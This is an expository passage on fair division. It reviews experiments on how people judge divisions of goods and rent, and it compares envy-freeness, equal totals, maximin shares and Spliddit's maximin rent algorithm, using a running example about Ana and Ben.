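Herreiner and Puppe (2007), in *Distributing Indivisible Goods Fairly*, analysed a 2001 questionnaire on fair division answered by 267 economics and law students at the University of Bonn. It contained ten imaginary problems, of which the law students answered eight. Each problem involved two or three people and three to six goods, and some also included money. In most problems, students acted as an impartial arbiter looking for the fairest division, and they could throw goods away.

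One problem was almost identical to the example above. Of the 223 students who divided the goods as in that example, 66 percent gave all the money to person 2, which made the totals equal. Only 15 percent gave it all to person 3, which removed her envy. In a similar problem, students imagined being the envious person. Of the 198 who chose the corresponding division of goods, 62 percent still used the money to make the totals equal or nearly so, and 12 percent gave it all to themselves. The choices were hypothetical, though, so students gave up no real money by being generous.

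Most students even threw away a good when doing so kept the totals close. In one problem, the first person valued three goods at 49, 46 and 5, and the second valued them at 47, 48 and 5. Seventy percent of the students gave each person one of the large goods and threw the small one away, for totals of 49 and 48. Only 23 percent gave the small good to the second person, for totals of 49 and 53. Throwing it away also removes envy, so this problem doesn't show whether the students wanted to keep the totals close or to avoid envy.

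Another problem isolated envy-freeness by including two Pareto optimal divisions with the same totals (40, 52 and 52), only one of which was envy-free. Sixty students chose the envy-free division and 27 chose the other, a difference too large to put down to chance. So when the totals are the same, people notice whether anyone would want to swap shares, or at least respond to something that goes with it. But 129 of the 216 students who had this problem chose neither division.

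In their written reasons, the students mostly described a procedure, usually giving each person the good they value most. Few students mentioned efficiency or envy by name, apart from those taking a course on theories of justice.

### What bargainers agreed to

The bargaining experiments, also at Bonn, tested whether people would choose differently with money at stake. The 204 participants worked in pairs or groups of three at networked computers, where they could see everyone's values, send proposals and chat. Pairs had ten minutes and groups of three had twelve, and any pair or group that failed to agree earned nothing for that round. Everyone got new partners after each round.

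Among pairs who knew the cash values, 82 percent of agreements had the smallest possible gap between the two totals. Across all the pairs' agreements, 51 percent were envy-free. In the groups of three, the corresponding figures were 70 and 31 percent. These percentages can't show what motivated people, because a division can satisfy both criteria, so Herreiner and Puppe also compared six matched problems for pairs. Each offered an even division, with totals one point apart, and an uneven one, with totals 17 points apart, both Pareto optimal.

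In three of the problems, the even division was also the envy-free one, and pairs chose it in 66 of 70 agreements. In the other three, the even division left one person envious and the uneven one did not, yet pairs chose the even division in 62 of 70 agreements and the envy-free one in only 4. The difference between the two sets of problems is statistically significant (p = 0.04), but it depends on a few agreements, and the analysis treats each person's five rounds as independent. Envy-freeness may have had some effect on these pairs' choices, but evenness had a far larger one.

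The groups of three also mostly put equal totals first. In one problem, they had the goods from the example above and 8 units of money. Half of the sixteen groups gave 6 units to person 2 and 1 to each of the others, so everyone's total was 46. No group gave person 3 extra money to make up for not getting A. Herreiner and Puppe conclude that envy-freeness is a secondary criterion, which matters when simpler ones don't settle the division.

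### Starting from an equal split

People will accept only so much waste to get an even division. *Inequality Aversion and Efficiency with Ordinal and Cardinal Social Preferences* (Herreiner and Puppe, 2009) describes a procedure that fits most of what pairs did. The pair starts with the most equal division and chooses it if it is Pareto optimal. Otherwise, they look for a division that makes both people better off, and take it unless it creates too much inequality. People differ in how much inequality they consider too much.

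The 192 participants in this study included the pairs from the experiments above, so it is partly a second analysis of the same bargains. In the most informative problem, one division gave each person 45 points and another gave them 46 and 75. Both people earn more under the second, but one of them gains only a single point. Of 43 agreements, 22 were for 45 each, 19 for 46 and 75, and 2 for something else. The equal split seems to have been a starting point even for pairs who left it, since 13 of the 19 who settled on 46 and 75 had mentioned 45 each in their chats.

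Other participants saw only how each person ranked the possible bundles, not what the bundles paid. They compared ranks instead, but were much less willing to waste value to make the division equal. In problems where the division with the most equal ranks was wasteful, only 6 of 186 agreements used it. Seeing exact totals seems to make people less willing to accept a gain that is larger for someone else, which is a reason for a mediator to be cautious about displaying both totals.

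For Ana and Ben, two divisions have the smallest possible gap of 5 points: the sofa-and-lamp split, and the one that gives Ana the desk and bike, for 40 points against Ben's 45. If they start from the sofa-and-lamp split, they can stop there, because it is Pareto optimal. If they start from 40 and 45, three divisions are better for at least one of them and worse for neither:

| Ana's share | Ana's points | Ben's points | Gap |
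|---|---|---|---|
| sofa, lamp | 60 | 55 | 5 |
| sofa | 50 | 70 | 20 |
| sofa, bike | 70 | 45 | 25 |

Someone who dislikes inequality will choose the sofa-and-lamp split from either starting point. That split also gives each person two items, which may make people more likely to choose it. In one of the problems with rankings only, two divisions improved on the equal split and had the same inequality in rank. Fourteen pairs chose the one that gave each person two goods, and three pairs chose the one that gave three goods to one person and one to the other.

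*Efficiency versus Equality in Bargaining* (Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen, 2018) reports a later experiment in which pairs avoided an equal outcome when it was wasteful, whereas about half of the Bonn pairs had accepted one. Many pairs in this experiment even turned down an equal and Pareto optimal outcome for an unequal one with higher total earnings. People who bargain like that might give Ana only the sofa, because that division has the highest total, 120 points against 115. A designer therefore can't assume that people always prefer small gaps.

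### Needs, tastes and beliefs

In all these experiments, every point counted the same. Outside the laboratory, Ben may give the lamp 15 points because his new room is dark, because he likes its shape, or because he thinks it is an antique. People don't think those 15 points should count the same way in each case.

Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984), in *On Dividing Justly*, showed this by giving the same numbers different meanings. Most of their respondents were applicants to the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, who answered one such question at the end of their entrance examination. They had to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados justly between Jones and Smith. In the needs version, both men want the fruit only for its vitamin F. Jones's body gets 100 milligrams from a grapefruit and nothing from an avocado, and Smith's gets 50 from either. In the tastes version, those numbers are the most each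 man would pay, in cents per pound. In the beliefs version, they are the milligrams each man thinks the fruit contains, and nobody knows the true amounts.

| Jones gets | Smith gets | Jones's and Smith's totals | Needs (163 people) | Tastes (122) | Beliefs (145) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 grapefruit, 6 avocados | the same | 600, 600 | 8% | 9% | 34% |
| 6 grapefruit | the rest | 600, 900 | 0% | 4% | 4% |
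| 8 grapefruit | the rest | 800, 800 | 82% | 28% | 51% |
| 9 grapefruit | the rest | 900, 750 | 8% | 24% | 4% |
| 12 grapefruit | 12 avocados | 1,200, 600 | 2% | 35% | 7% |

A rule that uses only the numbers must give the same answer in all three columns, whether the numbers stand for needs, tastes or beliefs. Most respondents equalised the totals for needs, but just over a quarter did so for tastes. For beliefs, a third ignored the numbers and split everything in half.

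The contrast grew when Yaari and Bar-Hillel lowered Smith's figure from 50 to 20. When the question was about needs, 82 percent again chose equal totals, which now meant giving Jones 4 grapefruit and Smith the other 8 and all the avocados. This was the only one of the five options that left anyone envious in the technical sense, because Jones would get twice as much vitamin from Smith's grapefruit as from his own. When the question was about tastes, 6 percent chose equal totals and 47 percent gave Jones all the grapefruit. So most people will accept a division that leaves someone envious if it meets a need, but few will if it satisfies a taste.

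Compensation for need has limits too. When Smith could extract only 9.1 milligrams from any fruit, equal totals would have left Jones with 2 grapefruit, and only 38 percent of 52 respondents chose that. In *Judgments of Distributive Justice*, Bar-Hillel (1992) reports that people give more to the less efficient user when the issue is need, and more to the more efficient one when it is pleasure. Real disputes are rarely clearly about one or the other, so it is hard to predict what people will find just.

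A mediator can at least ask the two people what they need. One rule is to meet needs first and then divide the remainder equally. In *Fair Division with Uncertain Needs and Tastes*, Tesfatsion (1985) calls this surplus-egalitarianism. If Ana agrees that Ben needs the lamp, he gets it. The most equal division of the other three items gives Ana the sofa, worth 50 to her, and Ben the desk and bike, worth 55 to him. This is the same allocation as the sofa-only split, which looked lopsided at 50 against 70, but the gap is only 5 points once both accept that the lamp met a need.

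Desert (what someone has earned by effort or contribution) needs a different adjustment. Yaari and Bar-Hillel list it among the grounds for unequal shares but leave it out of their experiments, where nobody has a prior claim. Suppose Ana paid two thirds of the furniture's price, and both agree that this entitles her to two thirds of the value. She should then get at least 66.7 points and Ben at least 33.3. Giving Ana the sofa and bike and Ben the desk and lamp meets both minimums, with 70 points for her and 45 for him. Ben would prefer her share, but envy-freeness assumes equal claims, and he has agreed that hers is larger. Getting that agreement is the hard part, since people tend to overstate what they have earned.

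### Choosing for other people

*How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once* (Gates, Griffiths and Dragan, 2020) put online participants in the position of a mediator, who chooses for others and gains nothing from the result. Each participant played a hotel manager who had to serve the same drink to two guests, and saw 20 tables showing how much each guest would enjoy each of four drinks. In one table, the first drink had the smallest gap between the guests' enjoyment scores (3 and 4), the second had the highest score for the guest who enjoyed it less (5 and 8), the third had the highest total (4 and 11), and the fourth had the highest score for a single guest (2 and 12).

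In a statistical model of the choices, protecting the worse-off guest was the rule that best described 83 percent of the 36 people in the basic version. The share was 63 percent when a robot manager made the choice, 83 percent when the robot served friends, and 71 percent when it served strangers. Gates and colleagues found no significant difference between the versions. Participants who served two or three drinks in a row mostly looked after the guest who was worse off over the whole series, which suggests that a mediator for weekly chores could balance them over a month.

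This fits leximin better than strict equality, because both guests like the second drink more than the first, even though its gap is larger. But the guests share a drink, so neither can envy the other's share. The task also left out need and desert, and asked which drink to serve, not which choice was fair. Gates and colleagues point out that people can answer those two questions differently.

### Envy-freeness or equal totals?

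The case for keeping envy-freeness as the target, whether or not it is popular, is that it doesn't require knowing whether a point means as much to Ana as to Ben, which nobody can check. If Ben complains that he would rather have Ana's share, the mediator can show him that, by his own numbers, his share is worth at least as much, and he can't dispute this without disputing what he entered. A mediator can't defend equal totals this way, because the fixed number of points hides how much each person cares overall. If Ben cares twice as much as Ana about the furniture, totals of 60 and 55 only look nearly equal.

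The bargaining results are limited because participants exchanged their points for cash, so equal points meant equal earnings. Herreiner and Puppe suspect that comparisons between people are unusually easy in the laboratory, and suggest that envy-freeness might matter more when people know only their own preferences, as when someone enters numbers privately on a website. But bargainers who saw only rankings still tried to compare themselves with each other, and about two thirds of Lee and Baykal's participants wanted visibly equal results from Spliddit. People seem to compare totals even when the numbers aren't comparable.

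Another problem from the questionnaire puts the two targets in direct conflict:

| | Good A | Good B | Good C | Good D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 5 | 47 | 45 | 3 |
| Person 2 | 45 | 5 | 48 | 2 |
| Person 3 | 23 | 25 | 32 | 20 |

Giving C to person 1, A to person 2, and B and D to person 3 yields exactly 45 points each. But person 1 would rather have B and D, worth 50 to him, and person 2 would rather have C, worth 48 to her. Giving B to person 1, C to person 2, and A and D to person 3 yields 47, 48 and 43 points, and nobody wants to swap. Person 3 may object that the others did better, but the mediator can answer that, by her own numbers, their shares are worth 25 and 32 to her and hers is worth 43. If persons 1 and 2 object to the equal division, the mediator can answer only that the totals match.

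The students split evenly, seventy for the equal division and seventy for the envy-free one, so a vote wouldn't settle which rule a designer should use. Of those who chose either, 68 percent of the law students preferred the envy-free division, compared with 46 percent of the economists. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025), which reuses these problems to test language models, notes a near-tie between the same two kinds of division in two similar problems.

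Giving everyone the same number of items does worse on this example, because four items can't be split evenly into three shares. The rule can be applied to Ana and Ben's four items, but of the six ways to give them two each, only the sofa-and-lamp split is envy-free. The rule's appeal is that anyone can check it without putting values on the items.

The arguments favour requiring envy-freeness first, then choosing the most equal division that meets it. Anyone who complains about their share can then be told that, by their own valuation, nobody else's is better, and the totals are as close as envy-freeness allows. For Ana and Ben, this leads to the sofa and lamp. Needs and unequal claims have to be considered first, though, because both can justify a share that somebody else envies.

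### Letting the parties choose the rule

Since people disagree about the rule, a mediator could let them choose it, but they have to choose before anyone sees a result. Otherwise, Ana will argue for leximin and Ben for maximum Nash welfare because each wants the lamp.

Few students used the theorists' terms, so definitions are a poor way to ask people which fairness rule they prefer. The mediator could instead show both people the same small example about strangers, such as the three-person problem with 5 units of money, and ask where the money should go. It should also ask whether anyone needs a particular item and whether the two people have equal claims.

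The wording of the question and the options offered will influence the answers. When participants in the drinks experiment imagined being one of the two guests without knowing which, 48 percent made choices that best fitted protecting the worse-off guest, compared with 83 percent in the basic version. That difference may be due to chance, but their reasons also changed. They wrote less about balance and more about playing safe or taking a gamble. Galeotti and colleagues found that bargainers were more likely to agree on an equal contract when it lay between two unequal ones than when there was only one unequal alternative. A mediator that offers three options therefore favours the middle one. Showing the options in pairs would avoid this.

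Explaining the rules first might help, but there is little evidence that it does. In a 2004 draft of their bargaining paper, Herreiner and Puppe suggested that people can learn to appreciate envy-freeness. In the problem with identical totals, 24 of 32 students from a course on distributive justice preferred the envy-free division, compared with 36 of 55 others. A gap that size could easily be due to chance, and the published questionnaire study reports no significant difference.

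Letting people choose the rule also has drawbacks. Some rules have weaker guarantees. If Ana and Ben choose a rule that gives each of them two items, for example, the mediator can no longer promise that neither will envy the other. Knowing the rule also helps people to exploit it. Under leximin, people can gain by appearing badly off. If Ana knows Ben's numbers and reports 30, 28, 32 and 10 for the sofa, desk, bike and lamp, instead of her true values of 50, 20, 20 and 10, leximin gives her the sofa and bike. She gets 70 points by her true values instead of 60, while Ben drops from 55 to 45 and envies her.

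Ana and Ben may also fail to agree on a rule, which gives them a second dispute. The mediator then has to use a default rule, and they should know what it is before they start to argue. Ana will have little reason to compromise if she knows that the default is leximin.

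## When no division is exactly fair, and when many are

A mediator that requires envy-freeness first can get stuck, because an envy-free division may not exist. Ana and Ben's furniture had two envy-free divisions. Suppose they instead own a piano, a chair and a mirror, which both value at 70, 20 and 10 points. If the items can't be split, whoever goes without the piano gets at most 30 points and would rather have the other person's share, so no division is envy-free.

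Rent has the opposite problem. Prices can move by a dollar at a time, so there are usually many envy-free divisions, and most people would find some of them absurd. Instead of settling for a weaker standard than envy-freeness, as it does for the piano, the mediator needs a stricter one to choose among these divisions.

### Weaker guarantees for whole items

Theorists deal with cases like the piano by weakening the definitions. Envy-freeness up to one item, which maximum Nash welfare guarantees, requires that whenever person i envies person j, there is some item g in j's share with

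Vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(Aⱼ \ {g}).

An allocation is proportional up to one item if each person would reach a proportional share with one more item. Whoever has less than 1/n of the total must be able to point to some item g outside their share with

Vᵢ(Aᵢ ∪ {g}) ≥ Vᵢ(G)/n.

The removal and the addition are both imaginary, and nobody's share changes.

The maximin share, which Spliddit's first algorithm for goods fell back on, is the value of the worst pile in the best possible split:

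MMSᵢ = the maximum, over all splits of G into piles T₁, …, Tₙ, of the smallest Vᵢ(Tⱼ).

For Ana and for Ben this is 30 points, because the best either can do is to put the piano in one pile and the chair and mirror in the other. If Ana gets the piano, four divisions remain, and Ben's share meets the criteria in some of them:

| Ana's share | Ben's share | Ben's points | Envy-free up to one item | Proportional up to one item | Maximin share |
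|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| piano | chair, mirror | 30 | yes | yes | yes |
| piano, mirror | chair | 20 | yes | yes | no |
| piano, chair | mirror | 10 | no | yes | no |
| everything | nothing | 0 | no | yes | no |

In the last row Ben gets nothing, yet the division is proportional up to one item, because adding the piano to his share would give him 70 points.

Proportionality implies the maximin share guarantee, since the worst of n piles can't be worth more than 1/n of the total. The maximin share guarantee implies proportionality up to one item, though the proof is longer. Envy-freeness up to one item also implies proportionality up to one item. If person i also received the most valuable item they lack, their enlarged share would be worth at least as much to them as any of the n original shares, and therefore at least 1/n of the total.

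A division can be envy-free up to one item without meeting the maximin share guarantee, and vice versa. When Ben has only the chair, he does not envy anyone by more than one item, but he gets less than his maximin share. Spliddit's 3-1-1 split of five equal items gave everyone their maximin share but was not envy-free up to one item, because a person with one item would still envy the person with three after one of the three was removed.

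With additive valuations, a computer can always quickly find a division that is envy-free up to one item. Two people can always get their maximin shares if one splits the items as evenly as she can and the other chooses. With three or more people, no division gives everyone their maximin share for some unusual sets of valuations.

### Pirates and treasure

*Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* describes an experiment that tested these criteria with 150 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant played one of four pirates dividing ten items of treasure, and the other three pirates were fictional. The experimenters drew each pirate's value for each item at random from $1 to $50. Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) later gave the same scenarios to language models and found most of them stricter than people. Their paper, *Fair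 Like Us?*, quotes a scenario in which the treasure is worth $236 to the participant. The participant gets a trophy and a jacket together worth $73, more than the $59 that proportionality requires.

The experiment used seven kinds of allocation. One was envy-free, one was proportional, and one was large, meaning that the participant got at least half of the total value. A fourth gave the participant a small share, worth less than their maximin share but no more than one item short of it. The other three each met only a weaker criterion, either the maximin share, proportionality up to one item, or envy-freeness up to one item. To distinguish these from the stricter kinds, the experimenters made sure that the participant got less than a quarter of the value in the first two of these and envied someone in the third.

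Each participant judged ten allocations, two each of five kinds. The 30 people in the first group saw small and large shares along with the three kinds based on a quarter of the total or the maximin share. The other four groups of 30 saw the two kinds based on envy in place of the small and large shares. The groups differed in what they could see and what they were asked. The acceptability question was "Do you find your share acceptable?" In the swap question, participants chose whether to keep their share or trade it for another pirate's, and the experimenters counted keeping it as a judgement that it was fair.

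| Group | Shares the participant saw | Valuations the participant saw | Question | Allocations judged fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | their own | their own | acceptability | 69% |
| 2 | everyone's | their own | acceptability | 81% |
| 3 | everyone's | their own | swap | 34% |
| 4 | everyone's | their own and some of the others' | acceptability | 65% |
| 5 | everyone's | their own and some of the others' | swap | 28% |

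In the first group, acceptance depended mainly on whether a share reached the maximin share. Participants accepted 78 percent of shares that were proportional up to one item and 85 percent of proportional shares. The test statistics in the paper imply that they accepted about 13 percent of small shares, 77 percent of maximin shares and 93 percent of large shares. They accepted small shares significantly less often than every other kind, and no other differences between kinds were significant. With 60 answers of each kind, though, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference as large as the one between 78 and 85 percent.

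Participants can't have been calculating their maximin shares, because that would have meant searching through tens of thousands of ways to split ten items into four piles. They probably had a rough sense of how large a share ought to be, and one wrote that anything above 25 percent was satisfactory. A maximin share of ten randomly valued items is usually not far below a quarter of the total, so it happened to be close to the point where people started to refuse.

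The experimenters conclude that proportionality up to one item may be the most useful criterion in practice, because a division that meets it always exists and is easy to compute. But the 78 percent depends on the items in the treasure. Ten items worth up to $50 each add up to about $255 on average, and a quarter of that is $64. In a treasure of average value, a share that is proportional up to one item is therefore worth at least $14, because the missing item is worth at most $50. If the list included a piano, a share worth nothing could meet the same definition. Some of the small shares that participants refused may also have been proportional up to one item, since the experimenters' definition of a small share doesn't exclude this.

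The conclusion also fits the first group better than the others. Among people who saw every share but only their own valuations, proportional shares did significantly better than maximin shares on the acceptability question, and better than both maximin shares and shares that were proportional up to one item on the swap question. A mediator dividing furniture should therefore aim to give each person at least their maximin share, and use proportionality up to one item only as a check that can reveal a bad division.

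### Two questions, two answers

People judge the same kinds of share differently depending on the question they are asked. Han and colleagues combine the groups that saw every share and find that people judged 73 percent of allocations fair on the acceptability question and 31 percent on the swap question. A company advertising its algorithm or a critic of it could quote whichever figure helped their case.

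The questions seem to measure different things. The experimenters trained statistical models to predict each answer from features of the allocation. The best predictors of acceptability were mostly features of the participant's own share, such as its fraction of the total value, while the best predictor of swapping was how much the participant could gain by trading. A person can find a share acceptable and still trade it for a better one.

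This also explains why participants kept envy-free shares significantly more often than any other kind on the swap question, whether or not they could see the other pirates' valuations. On the acceptability question, envy-free shares did no better than proportional ones. By definition, nobody can improve on an envy-free share by trading, so the swap question comes close to asking people to check whether a share is envy-free. Their answers show that most of them could find the most valuable share and wanted it, but are weaker evidence that they thought the other divisions unfair.

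The acceptability question has a different weakness, since it asks only about the participant's own share. Several participants said their share was acceptable but "it doesn't necessarily mean that it was fair for the whole crew". An evaluator should ask both questions, and a third about the division as a whole.

How much of the division people saw had a less consistent effect. Han and colleagues report that participants found their shares fairer when they saw how the rest of the treasure was divided, 81 percent against 69. But only the group that saw just its own share judged small shares, which lowered its figure. For the three kinds of share that both groups judged, the figures are 86 and 80 percent. That difference is not significant, though showing everyone the whole division did no detectable harm.

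Showing participants other people's valuations lowered acceptance from 81 to 65 percent. Participants in the fourth and fifth groups saw what each of the other pirates thought their own share and the participant's share were worth. The proportion who kept their treasure when offered a swap fell only from 34 to 28 percent, which is not significant. Participants who saw these valuations also mostly took longer and found the task harder. One reported having to decide "how much weight to put on each factor". In the fourth group, the statistical models predicted answers hardly better than a guess that everyone would accept, so it is unclear what these participants were weighing.

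Seeing the other pirates' valuations may have made some people more considerate. Participants who saw only their own valuations made 85 percent of the swaps that would benefit them. Those who could see both sides' valuations made 72 percent of the swaps that would benefit them but hurt the other pirate. These figures are not quite comparable, because the first also includes swaps that would have hurt nobody. Neither consideration nor greed had real consequences, because everyone earned a dollar whatever they chose and the other pirates didn't exist.

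This suggests showing Ana and Ben both shares and letting each check them against their own valuation. Like the bargaining experiments, it is a reason not to show Ana's points to Ben.

### Hiding the items that cause envy

There is another way to relax envy-freeness, which is to conceal part of the division. An allocation is envy-free up to k hidden items if there is a set S of at most k items such that nobody would envy anybody once those items were out of sight:

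Vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(Aⱼ \ S) for every pair i, j.

Each person sees their own full share and the other shares without the items in S, which the mediator hides. Under envy-freeness up to one item, people instead have to imagine that an item is gone.

Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues (2023), in *Hide, Not Seek*, compared the two approaches with 360 people on Mechanical Turk, again as pirates. Each participant saw twelve divisions of nine or ten items among three or five pirates and answered the swap question every time. One group of 120 saw allocations that were envy-free up to one item, meaning that removing one item from a share would end a person's envy of it, though the item could differ from person to person. A second group saw a stricter version, in which removing the same item would end everyone's envy of that share. The third group saw allocations with up to two hidden items. The experimenters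 told this group that the missing items might be in another pirate's chest or lost at sea, though the other pirates had all of them. Participants could earn a bonus that doubled their pay by collecting enough value over the twelve rounds, which gave them a reason to look for the best share.

People in the third group asked to swap 28 percent as often as those who saw the stricter version, and 17 percent as often as those who saw the ordinary one. These figures exaggerate the difference, because some of the third group's allocations were envy-free with nothing hidden. But even when one or two items were hidden, people in that group asked to swap only about a third as often as those who saw the stricter version.

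Hosseini and colleagues conclude that withholding information makes allocations seem fairer, but it may instead make people cautious. One participant called it "a no brainer to just never swap", and another said that keeping the share was the safest bet. The group with hidden information also took longer over each question and rated the questions as harder. When their own share was the best, they could not be sure of it, so they asked to swap more than four times as often as the people who saw the stricter version, though that group very rarely asked.

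An ethical objection to winning acceptance this way is that hiding items keeps people from complaining when they have reason to. In the questions where another pirate's share was worth more to the participant, the hiding group swapped about a third as often as the other two groups, and so more often kept treasure worth less than they could have had. An envy-free division gives Ana a reason to accept it that still holds when she has seen everything, while her reason to accept a division with hidden items may last only until moving day. The items in S are hidden to stop people from feeling envy, not to protect anybody's privacy.

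The method can be defended on the grounds that participants knew items were missing and that hiding an item doesn't change what anyone receives. Heirs may also have good reasons to keep their exact shares private from relatives. But this concern for privacy supports a rule that everyone agrees to in advance and that covers all the shares equally, not working out who would be envious and then choosing what to conceal. The method is also useless in a dispute between two people, since Ben knows that whatever he didn't get went to Ana.

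If Ana and Ben can exchange money, there is a better way to divide the piano, chair and mirror. If each point is worth $10, Ana can take the piano and pay Ben $200, while he keeps the chair and mirror. Each then has $500 in value, and neither would prefer the other's share. Rent division avoids the problem entirely because housemates already have to divide a sum of money.

### Too many fair rents

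Suppose Ana and Ben move into a flat with a large room and a small one for a rent of $1,000. Ana values the large room at $700 and the small one at $300, while Ben values them at $600 and $400. Ana should take the large room, because she values it more than Ben does. They still have to set its price, p, and Ben will pay the remaining 1,000 − p.

Ana is ahead by 700 − p in the large room and would be ahead by 300 − (1,000 − p) = p − 700 in the small one, so she doesn't envy Ben as long as p is at most 700. Ben is ahead by 400 − (1,000 − p) = p − 600 in the small room and would be ahead by 600 − p in the large one, so he doesn't envy Ana as long as p is at least 600. Any price from $600 to $700 for the large room is therefore envy-free.

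| Price of the large room | Price of the small room | Ana's value minus price | Ben's value minus price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 400 | 100 | 0 |
| 650 | 350 | 50 | 50 |
| 700 | 300 | 0 | 100 |

At $600 for the large room, Ana gets the whole benefit and Ben gets none, while at $700 Ben gets it all. The maximin solution is the envy-free division that gives the worst-off person the largest gain, which here means a price of $650. When two people each value the rooms at the full rent in total, the maximin price is always the average of their valuations for the large room, and both gain equally.

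*Which Is the Fairest (Rent Division) of Them All?* (Gal, Mash and colleagues, 2017) shows how bad the other envy-free prices can be. Three people share a flat that costs $3, and each values a different room at $3 and the other two at nothing. Charging the first person $3 and the others nothing is envy-free, because the first person would get no benefit from a free room she doesn't want. Charging everyone $1 is envy-free too. If two people's valuations were completely random, the envy-free prices would on average span a third of the rent. The range is much narrower when housemates nearly agree about what every room is worth.

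### Finding the price

Gal and colleagues compute the maximin solution in two steps. They first assign the rooms to maximize the sum of people's valuations for the rooms they get. Putting Ana in the large room and Ben in the small one gives 700 + 400 = 1,100, while swapping them gives 900.

Prices can make an assignment of people to rooms envy-free only if no other assignment has a higher total value. Under envy-free prices, each person's value minus price is at least as high in their own room as in the room another assignment would give them. If we add up these inequalities for everyone, the prices cancel because both assignments use every room once, so the envy-free assignment has at least as high a total value as the other. If several assignments tie for the highest total, the algorithm can choose any of them, because the same prices work for all of them and leave each person equally well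 off.

The second step is a linear program, a standard type of problem in which a computer maximises a quantity subject to constraints that involve only sums and fixed multiples of the unknowns. If we number the rooms so that person i has room i, and write Vᵢⱼ for person i's value for room j, the program is:

maximise R, subject to

- R ≤ Vᵢᵢ − pᵢ for every person i
- Vᵢᵢ − pᵢ ≥ Vᵢⱼ − pⱼ for every person i and room j
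- p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ = the total rent

The first line of constraints keeps R no larger than the worst-off person's benefit, so maximizing R maximizes that benefit. The second rules out envy, and the third ensures that the landlord gets paid. For Ana and Ben, R can be at most 700 − p and at most p − 600. As the price p rises, the first limit falls and the second rises, so R is largest when they are equal, at p = 650, which gives R = 50.

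The same program can minimise the gap between the best-off and worst-off person instead, if we change the first line. Gal and colleagues proved that there is no need to choose, because the maximin solution always has the smallest gap of any envy-free division. The reverse doesn't hold, as a real case from Spliddit shows. Three housemates had a rent of $2,935, and two sets of envy-free prices had the same gap:

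| | Person 1 ahead by | Person 2 ahead by | Person 3 ahead by | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin prices | $414 | $778 | $414 | $364 |
| Other prices | $656 | $656 | $292 | $364 |

Under the second set, the worst-off person ends up $121 worse off, and the gap is no smaller. When people divide furniture, aiming for envy-freeness, for equal totals or for the best outcome for the worst-off person can lead to different divisions. When they divide rent, a mediator can require envy-freeness and then choose an envy-free division that both makes the totals as equal as possible and leaves the worst-off person as well off as possible.

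### Asking people about their own rent

Spliddit's first rent algorithm found an envy-free division without looking for the best one. To see how much this mattered, Gal and colleagues took 1,358 rent problems that people entered on the site in 2015, excluding those that looked like trials, and analysed the ones with two to four housemates. Compared with an arbitrary envy-free division, the maximin solution reduced the gap between the best-off and worst-off person by 9 percent of the rent on average, and improved the worst-off person's position by 4 percent. Both measures improved in more than 90 percent of cases.

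They then asked people who had used Spliddit that year to judge the two solutions. Of the 344 people they emailed, 46 took part, for $10 each. Participants saw their own flat, their own valuations and the room the algorithm had assigned them. The experimenters changed the housemates' names and altered their valuations by up to 15 percent to protect their privacy. Participants saw the arbitrary prices and the maximin prices in random order, along with a picture of how much each person gained. For each set of prices, they rated from 1 to 5 how happy they were with getting their room at that price and how fair the division was for everyone else.

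One participant, whom the paper calls Hugo, came out $21 ahead under the arbitrary prices, while his housemates came out $186 and $825 ahead. "It looks like I am overpaying," he wrote. Under the maximin prices, all three came out $344 ahead.

Participants rated the maximin solution significantly higher on both questions (p < 0.04), in flats of two, three and four people. In a shorter version of the paper, Gal and colleagues reported an average difference of more than one point, which is large on a five-point scale.

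Participants' higher ratings of their own outcomes need explaining, because the prices always add up to the same rent. A lower price for Hugo means a higher price for somebody else, so the average benefit in a household stays the same. People who were far behind may have gained more satisfaction than people who were far ahead lost, or some of those ahead may also have preferred the even prices. It is also possible that most of the 13 percent who answered the email had gained. Gal and colleagues attribute the higher ratings to the smaller gaps, which many participants mentioned in their comments.

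This is some of the best evidence that people care about more than envy-freeness, because the participants were judging rooms they had considered renting. But the first question measures satisfaction, and neither measures acceptance, since participants didn't have to pay the new prices and couldn't refuse them. The maximin solution was also compared with a weak alternative, so the study doesn't show that people prefer it to splitting the rent by floor area or to whatever they would have agreed among themselves. Spliddit has used the maximin solution since April 2015.

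Some objections concern the valuations themselves. Ana pays $650 for a room that Ben would pay only $600 for, because she told the algorithm how much she liked it. Gal and colleagues accept that a person might find it unfair to pay more for a strong preference when a housemate is indifferent. They defend the method by arguing that people have to give only one number per room, which they find easy.

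### Budgets and small errors

A valuation also doesn't show what a person can afford. *Fair Rent Division on a Budget* (Procaccia, Velez and Yu, 2018) quotes a Spliddit user who had the tightest budget in his flat and got a room that was too expensive for him. Limits like his can rule out envy-freeness. If two people both value one room at $800 and the other at $200, the better room has to cost $800 to prevent envy, so no envy-free division is possible if neither can pay more than $600.

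If Ana can pay at most $620, the envy-free prices for the large room shrink to the range from $600 to $620. The best price for the worse-off person is then $620, which puts Ana $80 ahead and Ben $20 ahead. If she can pay at most $590, she can't afford any envy-free price. Adding a budget constraint to the linear program is not enough, because assignments that were interchangeable without budgets no longer are. If two people value the same room equally and only one can afford it, the algorithm has to give it to that person. Procaccia and colleagues found a fast method that handles this. When no envy-free division fits the budgets, it can find the envy-free division that keeps the largest budget overrun as small as possible.

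The other weak point is accuracy. People often value rooms after a single viewing, and the maximin solution can leave them on the edge of envy. Peters, Procaccia and Zhu (2022), in *Robust Rent Division*, give an example with a rent of $1,000:

| | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's values | 300 | 400 | 300 |
| Bob's values | 300 | 700 | 0 |
| Charlie's values | 300 | 100 | 600 |
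| Maximin prices | 100 | 500 | 400 |
| Robust prices | 200 | 450 | 350 |

Alice gets room 1, Bob room 2 and Charlie room 3. At the maximin prices, each of them values their room at $200 more than its price. But Bob also values Alice's room at $200 more than its price, so if he finds damp after moving into room 2 and decides the room is worth only $600, he will envy her.

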